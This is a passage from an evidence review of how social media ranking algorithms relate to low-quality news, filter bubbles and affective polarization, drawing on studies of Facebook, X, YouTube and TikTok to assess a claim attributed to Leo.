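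Platforms also differ in which political side's news draws more reactions. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news across seven social media platforms*, found that conservative news drew more reactions on platforms where most of the news was conservative, and liberal news drew more where most was liberal. But lower-quality news drew more reactions per post on all seven platforms, even where no algorithm ranked posts by engagement. The researchers suspect that users' own preferences explain this more than algorithms do.

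Their finding shifts some of the blame from the algorithm to users. An engagement-based ranking can only amplify reactions that people already have, and if people react more to poor material in a chronological feed, removing the algorithm would not stop them. The finding is compatible with Leo's claim that algorithms "reward" quick emotion, since an algorithm can reward reactions it did not cause. It fits less well with the view that the algorithm is the source of the problem.

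Companies also define engagement differently. In 2021 TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment, while Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. A soothing video would do well under TikTok's formula, and a post that starts an argument would do well under Twitter's. Leo writes of algorithms designed to maximize engagement as though they were all alike, and the best evidence for what they do comes from a single platform.

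### Do feeds penalize reflection?

None of the studies above measures whether feeds penalize slower, more reflective responses. Milli and colleagues asked about emotions, hostility and preference, but not whether a tweet was thoughtful, and people can think for a long time before writing an angry tweet.

Li and Gao come closest to addressing this question. In September 2026 they applied the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking to the reactions on X. They class likes and retweets as fast, since each takes one click, and replies and quotes as slow, since the user has to read something and write a response. The formula adds up the predictions for all these reactions, so a high chance of fast reactions can make up for a low chance of slow ones. With the 2023 weights, for example, a 27% chance of a like counted as much as a 1%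 chance of a reply. A post could therefore reach many people through one-click reactions even if the system predicted no replies or quotes.

They then asked whether this helps misinformation. They labelled tweets by the reliability of the news sites they linked to, and compared tweets with the same total number of reactions. On tweets linking to unreliable sites, 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes were replies, compared with 46.4% on tweets linking to reliable sites. They also rebuilt a version of Twitter's 2023 ranking and ran 5,000 tweets through it a hundred times under each of several scoring rules. When a rule held a tweet back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes, tweets with unreliable links lost up to about 8% of their share of exposure.

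Changing the weights did not achieve this. Of the 2,083 other combinations the researchers tried, 74.3% made the gap between unreliable and reliable tweets worse. X's own cut in the reply weight, from 13.5 to 5, left the gap about the same in the simulation and hardly changed the order of the posts.

This is not evidence that X penalizes slow responses. The formula gave a reply far more weight than a like, so it favoured effort, though it did not require any. Unreliable tweets received, on average, about a third as many views as reliable ones. Li and Gao claim that a different scoring rule would have given them even fewer.

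Li and Gao's result also depends on replies being thoughtful. In the water charges example, the provocation won because people wanted to reply to it, and few of those replies would have been careful. Li and Gao tested the assumption and found that longer tweets and tweets by well-regarded accounts drew a larger share of replies, and that the new rule still helped when they sorted the reactions in three other ways. But these tests concern the tweets that attract replies, not what the replies say, and a short insult can take only slightly longer to write than a like takes to click.

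X's staff seem to have run into the same problem. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and a labelled post is supposed to get no points for the replies the model predicts. He could not confirm that this is in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. X also hides some replies for 30 days if the user sent them seconds after a stranger's post. That rule is aimed at spam, but it penalizes haste, which is the opposite of what Leo describes.

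Reading time might be a better sign of reflection than replies. In 2023 Twitter's formula gave no weight to pausing on a post, which Narayanan welcomed because people pause on trashy things they can't help staring at. X has since started counting viewing time. In August, each second of predicted viewing was worth 0.004 points, so it took 125 seconds to match a like predicted with certainty. In October Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, though how this would change people's feeds was unclear, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long article is at least some evidence of attention, but staring at a car crash for the same amount of time would earn the same points for viewing time.

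The Italian text of the message, which has "expressions" where the English has "responses", can be read more literally to mean that someone who needs three days to write a good answer gets less attention than someone who needs three minutes. This is probably true. X removes posts above a certain age before it ranks anything. Mick puts the limit at 48 hours, though JOPR warns that it varies with where the post comes from. In Li and Gao's data, replies to a tweet peaked on average less than two hours after it appeared, and by the third day most of the interested people have moved on. But a chronological feed is even harsher, because it puts every post below the newer ones, while engagement ranking can keep a good post near the top for a day or more. If speed is the problem, it existed before engagement ranking.

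The rest of the claim is an inference from the formula. The system can only count what people do on the platform. If someone reads a post, thinks about it over dinner and changes her mind, the system counts only a few seconds of viewing time. With about 35 places in each batch, a post that mostly has this effect will tend to lose its place to one that prompts replies, and its author may well notice and write differently next time. In that sense, a feed can penalize reflection even if nobody designed it to. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens. Researchers would have to ask readers which posts made them think, as Milli and colleagues asked which posts made them angry.

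## Do feeds put people in bubbles of agreement and outrage?

Most people's feeds lean toward their own side, but only a minority see almost nothing else. On Facebook in 2020, the typical American user got half of their feed from like-minded sources and about a seventh from the other side. Researchers still disagree about how much of that lean came from the algorithm rather than from users' choice of friends and pages. The evidence supports Leo's phrase "easy outrage" more than "easy consensus", because audits of Twitter and TikTok found that their algorithms promoted political attacks.

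### Three things people call a bubble

Someone in a bubble sees mostly views like their own. An algorithm can create what the writer Eli Pariser called a "filter bubble" by leaving out what the other side posts. People can also create their own bubbles by choosing friends, pages and channels that agree with them. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet made such "echo chambers" easier to build, as Solomon Messing (2023) recounts in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*.

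Leo's "easy consensus" could arise in either way. His "easy outrage" suggests that people do encounter the other side, but mainly through hostile posts, such as their own side's attacks on its opponents or the opponents' attacks on them. These people may see their opponents every day, so counting like-minded posts would miss the problem.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that an algorithm hides opponents' posts, researchers have to compare the posts a user could have seen with those the ranking showed them. To show that people choose whom they hear from, researchers have to look at whom users follow and what they click. Measuring outrage requires judging the tone of posts, but the largest studies mostly recorded who posted them.

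### Facebook in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, on several unusually large studies. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured what American adults who used Facebook at least once a month saw there that summer. They used Facebook's estimate of each user's politics and classified pages and groups by the politics of their audiences.

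The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources, 14.7% from the other side and the rest from sources in neither camp. About one user in five (20.6%) got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources, and slightly more (23.1%) got less than a quarter. In the Italian text of his message, Leo writes that algorithms close people into bubbles. That describes a minority of users, though a fifth of Facebook's American users is more than 40 million people. Much of the content from like-minded sources wasn't political. Politics made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and a conservative friend's holiday photos counted as like-minded for a conservative.

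In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) examined the algorithm's part in this. For 208 million users, they compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds, the news that did appear, and the news people reacted to. They scored segregation at each stage from 0, when liberals and conservatives all visit the same outlet, to 1, when they share none. Segregation rose from each stage to the next. They also found a large body of news that only conservatives read, with no liberal equivalent, which contained most of the misinformation.

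Messing disputes the finding that segregation rises between the news available to users and the news displayed to them. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he points out that segregation rose after ranking when the researchers counted by website but hardly changed when they counted by individual web page. He considers the second count better because sites such as YouTube carry material from both sides, which a site-wide average hides. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking increased segregation in posts by users and Facebook pages but greatly reduced it in posts from groups, and that the bubble on the right grew whichever way they counted.

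Messing is a former Facebook researcher and a co-author of *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), a study of 10.1 million users. It concluded that people's own choices limited what they saw from the other side more than ranking did. Messing has since acknowledged that the study did not account for Facebook's friend suggestions. An algorithm that suggests friends, pages and groups also shapes the choices researchers attribute to users, so the effects of algorithms and user choice are not fully separate.

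Nyhan and colleagues also tested the effect of weakening a bubble. They randomly chose about half of 23,377 volunteers and, for three months around the election, moved posts from like-minded sources lower in their feeds.

| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Sources in neither camp replaced more of the missing like-minded posts than opposing sources did, and people became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. None of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization, changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. This counts against Leo's claim that bubbles increase polarization. But the experiment lasted only three months, and for ethical reasons the researchers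 didn't test strengthening people's bubbles, which might have a larger effect than weakening them.

These measurements also come from an older version of Facebook. González-Bailón and Lazer note that since 2020 the company has added posts selected purely by its algorithm to users' feeds, so what users see now depends less on who their friends are.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to ever more extreme videos, an idea that became known as the rabbit hole. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and finds little support for it. Earlier studies using simulated accounts found only slight increases in extremity, and people who watched extreme channels tended to subscribe to them already or to arrive through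 links on other sites. Liu and colleagues also checked transcripts and found that the videos recommended after an extreme video were slightly more moderate than it was. However, YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so Tufekci may have been right about the earlier one.

Liu and colleagues then ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants used a copy of YouTube to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations came from the same side as the video they had just watched, while the others got two from each side.

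The slanted menu raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. People also picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, so in this setting the menu affected choices somewhat more than people's own preferences did.

Their opinions hardly changed. In one of the studies, the slanted recommendations made conservatives slightly more conservative, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Almost every other effect on attitudes was too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, the researchers simulated a rabbit hole by assigning some people increasingly extreme videos, and that had no substantial effect either. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which is long for a persuasion experiment, but we can learn little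 from them about people who watch every evening for years.

### How personalization could narrow a feed

The Facebook and YouTube studies leave open how a feed might become one-sided without anyone at the platform intending it. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. In their model, readers arrive one at a time, see ten news articles ranked by popularity, click one and may then like or share it. Each click adds points to the article, which can move it up for the next reader:

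points = (1 + bonus, if the reader likes or shares the article) × (1 in the ranking for the reader's own political group; 1 − personalization in the rankings for other groups)

The groups are left, center and right. With personalization at 0, everyone sees the same ranking. At 1, each group's ranking depends only on its own members' clicks.

The researchers first measured how people behave when articles appear in random order. They showed 432 Americans articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, on four topics including vaccination and immigration. Moving an article up one place made a click 9% more likely, so the top article was about twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People preferred articles that matched their own position. After clicking, participants with extreme views liked or shared the article about half the time, compared with 30–40% for everyone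 else.

The model's results depend mainly on that last difference. With a bonus of 100, a click from someone who likes or shares half the time adds 51 points on average, compared with 36 for someone who does so 35% of the time. Readers with extreme views therefore have more influence on the ranking. With full personalization, no clicks from the other side offset theirs, so the moderates in their own group find extreme articles at the top of the list.

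In the second experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed with every click. Some rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everyone, while others were fully personalized and included the bonus of 100. With personalization and the bonus, left- and right-leaning readers clicked extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and centrist articles 15–20% less. Extreme-right articles ranked 7.7 on average in the shared ranking and 3.2 in the one for right-leaning readers. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

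The researchers tested personalization and the bonus on people only in combination, so the experiment cannot show which one caused the harm. In their simulations, personalization separated left from right more than the bonus did. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of participants suggests, because everyone who used a ranking affected the people who used it after them, and there were only three separate rankings for each topic and condition.

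The result suggests a mechanism that may operate on real platforms, but it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is there. Every participant had to click a political article, whereas Facebook users can scroll past politics. The researchers supplied equal numbers of articles from each position and labelled them left, center or right, while real feeds depend on what friends post and seldom carry such labels. D'Ignazi and colleagues think the effect could be stronger on real platforms, which also count comments and other reactions. Nobody has tested that. The experiment also recorded only clicks, so it did not measure what participants came to believe.

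### TikTok since 2024

TikTok is a better place to look for an algorithm's influence because its algorithm picks nearly everything in the main feed. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report 323 tests with simulated accounts. According to their preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favoring one party and then watched TikTok's recommendations for six days.

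As the election approached, TikTok showed accounts on both sides more content from their own side, as the bubble theory predicts. But Republican accounts got about 11.8% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the other side. Differences in likes, views, comments and followers did not explain the gap.

That tilt may not have lasted. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 simulated American accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Accounts simulating interest in one side of US politics mostly got videos from that side, and the mix did not become more one-sided over 15 days. But four accounts that liked videos from both sides got mostly left-leaning ones. The researchers suspect this was related to events in the news.

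The topic mattered even more than the side. Accounts that had started with politics kept getting more videos about it than about cooking, the other subject they watched. Accounts that had started with climate change saw only six videos about it, because TikTok showed them cooking videos instead. Videos about vaccines also became less frequent. A TikTok user who watches both cooking and climate denial videos might therefore not stay in a climate bubble.

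Simulated accounts show how an algorithm responds to a viewer with simple tastes, but they don't show what real people see. The accounts in the 2025 tests liked every suitable video from one side and skipped the other side's, which gave TikTok's algorithm little basis for recommending anything else. An account also has to signal its preferences strongly enough to affect its recommendations. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan election videos did not get meaningfully political recommendations.

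Most of this research is American, but Pecher and colleagues cite a large study of YouTube Shorts about Taiwan's presidential election and the South China Sea dispute. The recommendations quickly moved on to entertainment and other subjects, which is the opposite of a political bubble.

### Meeting opponents through attacks

A Democrat with a feed like those in the 2024 TikTok tests would hear more from Republicans, but often in the form of attacks. Hazem Ibrahim described the extra content as "anti-Democratic content being pushed to Democratic-leaning accounts", according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking in 2023 also favored hostility, but toward the reader's opponents.

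Some of the hostility people see in their feeds comes from their own side. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources on Facebook, uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, even though they saw more posts from the other side. The drop is small, but it suggests that posts from one's own side about the other can contain both agreement and outrage.

Outrage doesn't require personalization either. In *Ranking for Engagement*, a theoretical paper behind the D'Ignazi model, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) show that rewarding likes and shares can push extreme items from both sides up a ranking that everyone shares. Readers would then see plenty of content from the other side, but too much of it would be extreme. A platform that stopped personalizing its feed but kept rewarding likes and shares could therefore break up its bubbles and still make people angry.

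Building feeds from what users say they want to see could leave them with less outrage but more agreement. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built this way were calmer largely because they left out opponents. The researchers also tried a variant that, among tweets a person had rated equally, put those without attacks on the other side first. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side, even though there were few tweets to choose from.

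## Do feeds increase polarization?

Hostile political posts make people feel slightly colder toward the other party, but researchers have not shown that engagement-based feeds as a whole do the same. This coldness, called affective polarization, did not measurably change when researchers switched Facebook's algorithm off in 2020 or X's on or off in 2023, although X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right. Americans were also growing colder toward the other party long before feeds existed. Leo's claim that algorithms increase polarization is plausible, but he states it with more confidence than the evidence supports.

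### Measuring dislike

The usual American figures come from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey that has used the feeling thermometer with voters since the 1960s. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reproduces the question, in which interviewers explain that 50 degrees means feeling neither warm nor cold and that a lower rating means "you don't care too much for that group".

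A person's polarization score is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party, so it can rise even if they like their own party no better than before. This is roughly what has happened to the average American partisan. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* puts partisans' average rating of their own party at 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024. Their average rating of the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6 over the same period, widening the gap from 22.7 to 49.5.

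Most democracies have more than two parties, so comparing countries takes an extra step. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, calculate for each person:

gap = rating of own party − average rating of the other parties, weighted by how many supporters each has

The estimated average gap among people in the United States who name a party was 27.4 points in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020.

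The thermometer is an imprecise measure. According to Good Authority, people who fill in the survey alone rate the other party 6 to 8 points lower than people who answer an interviewer, presumably because they feel less need to be polite. A low rating also does not necessarily mean hatred. Some evidence suggests that people asked about "the Democratic Party" think mainly of its leaders and activists, so a Republican could rate the party at 10 and still get on well with a Democratic neighbor.

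Disagreement over policy needs a different measure. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to divide ANES respondents into two groups based only on their answers on political issues, then measures how far apart the groups are. It found that Americans moved apart between 1988 and 2024, mostly from 2008 to 2020. The researchers ignored party labels because the parties can move further apart on the issues without anyone changing their mind. This happens when conservative Democrats become Republicans and liberal Republicans become Democrats, which political scientists call sorting.

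Dislike, policy opinions and party loyalty can therefore change independently. A voter can come to favor stricter immigration policy without changing her party or her opinion of the other party. An experiment that measures only dislike would miss that change, so it matters what each study of X measured.

### Switching off Facebook's algorithm in 2020

The best-known test came from the same collaboration between academics and Meta that measured how many like-minded posts Facebook users saw. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed.

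The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw. Savchuk (2023), who interviewed the study's co-leader Neil Malhotra, reports in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that Facebook users with this feed saw more political posts and more posts that Meta's software rated untrustworthy. They also saw fewer slurs, and more posts from moderate sources and from sources with politically mixed audiences. They spent much less time on Facebook and more on sites such as TikTok, YouTube and Reddit.

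The researchers found no measurable effect on how extreme people's views were, how hostile they felt toward the other side, how much they knew about politics, or whether they signed petitions or went to rallies. In a related experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Polarization did not change, but people knew less about the news. Malhotra's explanation is that political attitudes are "very sticky", and that people who find their feed dull can get the same material from cable television or elsewhere online.

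A result like this is only as informative as the smallest effect the study could have detected. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham puts the effect on affective polarization in the Meta experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations. Based on the spread of Americans' scores in 1978, that is less than one degree on the feeling thermometer, so the experiments would probably have detected a two-degree shift.

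Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, nevertheless thinks the experiments were too limited to show that social media isn't to blame. They reduced each participant's exposure to political content for a short time, after Facebook had already cut back on partisan material, and left the participants' friends and family with their ordinary feeds. He roughly estimates that the total effect of social media on the country could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. Twenty times 0.03 standard deviations would be 0.6, over half of the rise in American polarization since 1978. He acknowledges that this multiplier is a guess, but it illustrates why a small effect in an experiment doesn't rule out a large one across the country.

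### The dispute over the emergency changes

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group had not seen Facebook's ordinary feed. Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. The original paper did not mention these changes. About 50 of the study's 90 days fell after election day.

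Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of links to over a thousand news outlets, and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the months after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but a good part of that difference may have come from the emergency measures. Meta ended those measures in March 2021, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

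This criticism is mainly about misinformation, but it also bears on polarization, although Bagchi and colleagues did not measure anyone's attitudes. If untrustworthy political news makes people more hostile, the control group had an unusually mild feed, and the chronological feed might have looked better against Facebook's normal ranking. Nobody outside Meta can check this, because the company has not published what most of the 63 changes did or when they took effect.

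The original researchers replied that their conclusions stood and that their paper had warned a different ranking could have given different results. They agreed that readers should not apply the findings to the algorithms Facebook used at other times. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project independently, said the researchers had not discussed the changes much.

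The dispute also revived doubts about Meta's part in the research. The company paid the costs, handled users' data and supplied 12 of the co-authors, though it had no right to approve the findings. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the outside academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". They probably did, but a company that knows what researchers are measuring can still change its product during the study. Later researchers found ways to study X without the platform's help.

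### Switching X's algorithm on and off in 2023

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In 2023 X let users choose between the "For You" feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand.

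The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For people who switched feeds, the comparison group was people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
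| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

None of the effects in the right-hand column is statistically significant, but the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are. For example, among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, 42.5% of those who switched the algorithm on prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, compared with 37.8% of those who kept the chronological feed. The estimated difference is 4.7 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

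A browser extension collected the first 100 posts in each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal ones 3% more likely. It made posts from news organizations 58% less likely to appear and posts from political activists 27% more likely. Users responded by following more conservative accounts, especially activists. Afterward, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never had. Anyone who then switched it off would have kept seeing posts from the accounts they had followed.

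People who choose a chronological feed are somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news than other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got much the same results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control. The results also come from X in 2023, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. An algorithm that favored the left or both sides might have had different effects.

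The study counts against Leo's claim if polarization means hostility. On this evidence, a real commercial algorithm changed people's opinions about Ukraine without changing how they felt about the other party. If polarization means disagreement, the study may support him. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly moved among Democrats, which would push the two sides further apart on the issues. But the researchers warn that their sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

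### Adding and removing hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, left X's algorithm on and changed only the position of hostile political posts. The study appeared in *Science* in November 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

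For the first three days, the extension only recorded what participants did. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, so they saw 91% fewer of them than their control group. In a parallel experiment, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from the feeds of other participants on the same political side, which raised exposure to such posts by 23%.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, while those who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Short surveys inside the feed showed that extra hostile posts made participants about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale, and fewer made them about 5 points less angry. The final survey found no difference in emotions, so the anger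 probably passed quickly.

Three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their feeds, so it is unlikely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The size of the effects is much less certain. The warming could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the range for the cooling is similarly wide. Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a few. This may be partly because the added posts were among the most hostile available, but with ranges this wide, the real effects could differ a good deal in size.

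Tucker and Allen welcomed the method in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (*Science*, 2025) because researchers can rarely get a platform to cooperate, and because a platform's later changes can make old findings obsolete. The method also lets researchers test rankings that no company has tried.

Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, so their experiment does not show that engagement-based ranking favors hostile posts. Evidence that it does comes from a 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues, which found more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one. Together, the two studies suggest that ranking could polarize people by showing them more hostile posts, which make them colder toward political opponents. Yet Gauthier and colleagues tested both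 steps at once, on the same platform, and found no increase in affective polarization.

### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain why Meta's experiment found no effect on polarization. By 2020, Facebook's algorithm had been suggesting friends, pages and groups to users for years. A chronological feed changes the order of posts but still draws them from those same accounts, so switching off the algorithm is a poor test of the effects it has already had.

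This does not explain why turning on X's algorithm did not change hostility. Part of the reason may be that an algorithm changes many things at once. X's algorithmic feed showed more posts from activists than the chronological one, but also a fifth more entertainment and far less news. Facebook's chronological feed showed more political content and fewer slurs than its algorithmic one. Some of these changes could make people colder toward the other party while others make them warmer, so that the average effect is near zero. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts, so no other change offset the effect.

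They also chose people who were likely to react. Every participant identified with a party and had a feed that was at least 5% political, a requirement that excluded about a quarter of those they screened. They asked about feelings the next day, whereas Gauthier and colleagues asked a broader group of users after seven weeks. If hostile posts affect people less as they get used to them, a short experiment will find a larger effect than a long one.

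All these studies compare people who live in the same society, so they cannot detect harm that affects the treatment and control groups alike. If ranking rewards angry posts, some people will learn to write angrier ones, and politicians and journalists may do so too. Their posts then reach people with chronological feeds, and television carries them to people who have never used X. Malhotra has suggested studying politicians and campaign workers, who may be more affected than ordinary users and have far more influence on public debate.

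Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. This fits their explanation, because people who leave stop seeing the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm's selections. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of using Facebook at all.

### What two degrees amounts to

Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects with about three years of the long decline in how Americans rate the other party (3 years for the warming and 3.6 for the cooling). The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends on which data series one uses.

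| How Americans rate the other party | Average fall per year | Years equal to 2.11 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Boxell and colleagues' trend up to 2020 | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| University of Arizona, 1978–2024 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Good Authority, answers given to an interviewer, 1978–2024 | 0.48 | 4.4 |

2.11 degrees is about 8% of the fall since 1978 in the University of Arizona's series, which is a lot for one week and one kind of post.

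But the experiment showed only that people gave a slightly different rating the day after a week with a different feed, and nobody knows how long the difference lasted. The phrase "three years of polarization" makes it sound as if the experiment reversed three years of history. It also obscures the fact that the effect must level off or fade. If every week added another 2.11 degrees, thirteen weeks would undo the whole decline since 1978, which nobody believes.

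The comparison also treats the decline as steady. Boxell and colleagues found that the gap between the parties grew by 0.28 points a year before 2000 and by 0.93 afterward. A two-degree change would therefore take over seven years at the earlier rate but little more than two at the later one. The two sources also asked different people different questions. Piccardi and colleagues asked partisan X users about the other party's supporters, while the ANES has, since the 1980s, asked a cross-section of Americans about the parties themselves. People also give lower ratings when they fill in the survey alone than when they talk to an interviewer, and that difference is about three times the experiment's effect.

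### Countries, generations and older causes

Affective polarization has fallen in several wealthy democracies even as their citizens went online, which suggests that feeds are not its main cause. Boxell and colleagues combined 149 surveys from twelve such countries, going back about four decades. Polarization rose fastest in the United States, by 5.6 points a decade, followed by Switzerland at 5.1. It rose more slowly in France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. NBER's *Affective Polarization in the Wealthy, Democratic World*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study with nine countries, notes that internet access grew faster in the countries where polarization fell.

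This is decent evidence against a simple link between feeds and polarization, but it has gaps. The researchers counted people with internet access and people who got news online, not hours spent in ranked feeds. Four decades is also too long a period for judging a technology that spread in the 2000s. From 2000 on, polarization trended upward in all twelve countries except Britain and Germany, though only the American rise was statistically clear. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* cites a study of twenty Western democracies by Gidron and colleagues, which found that dislike of other parties had grown in the years before 2017. The more recent figures therefore fit Leo's claim better than the long-run ones.

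Comparisons between age groups suggest that feeds are not the main cause of polarization. In *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, a Cato Institute research brief, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined several measures of polarization into an index and followed it over about twenty years. The index rose twice as much among Americans aged 65 and over as among those under 40, who used social media far more. The researchers acknowledge that polarized young people might have affected their elders indirectly, by pushing news outlets and politicians toward more extreme positions, but they think this effect would have to be implausibly large for the internet to be the main cause.

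The American decline also started too early for ranked feeds to have set it off. According to Good Authority, people who spoke to an interviewer rated the other party at 48 degrees in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Thus 17 of the 22 degrees of decline came by 2016, the year Twitter introduced its ranked feed. Facebook started ranking posts before then, but after the 1990s.

Researchers have proposed many causes older than feeds, including partisan cable news, racial divisions, inequality and the sorting of liberals and conservatives into separate parties. In the data from twelve countries, polarization among voters is most clearly linked to polarization among politicians. Politicians may be responding to voters as much as voters are to politicians, and twelve countries are too few to settle the matter. Still, Good Authority reasonably argues that when parties offer increasingly different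 plans for a country, their supporters are likely to like the other side less. Some of the dislike measured by feeling thermometers is therefore a judgment about politics, which a calmer feed would not necessarily change.

The growth in disagreement over policy fits the timing of social media better, since Young and colleagues found that Americans' opinions moved apart mainly between 2008 and 2020. But those years also included a financial crisis, the Obama and Trump presidencies and a pandemic. Petrova (2026) reports in *American issue polarization surged after 2008 as the left moved further left* that the trend does not seem to be global, although the largest platforms operate worldwide.

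Cunningham weighs much the same evidence and concludes that social media probably does not account for most of the rise in American polarization. That seems right, though feeds may still have made an existing problem worse, particularly since 2000, when the rise sped up.

### How much of Leo's sentence holds up

Leo writes that algorithms increase polarization by grouping people into bubbles. Experimental evidence supports a narrower claim, that a feed with more hostile political posts makes American partisans on X feel a little colder toward the other side, at least until the next day.

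Engagement-based ranking could plausibly have this effect on a larger scale, by promoting such posts and encouraging people to write them. Leo does not say how much polarization increases, so even a small lasting increase would make him right. But no experiment has found that a platform's own ranking raises affective polarization, and the one experiment that turned such a ranking on found no change.

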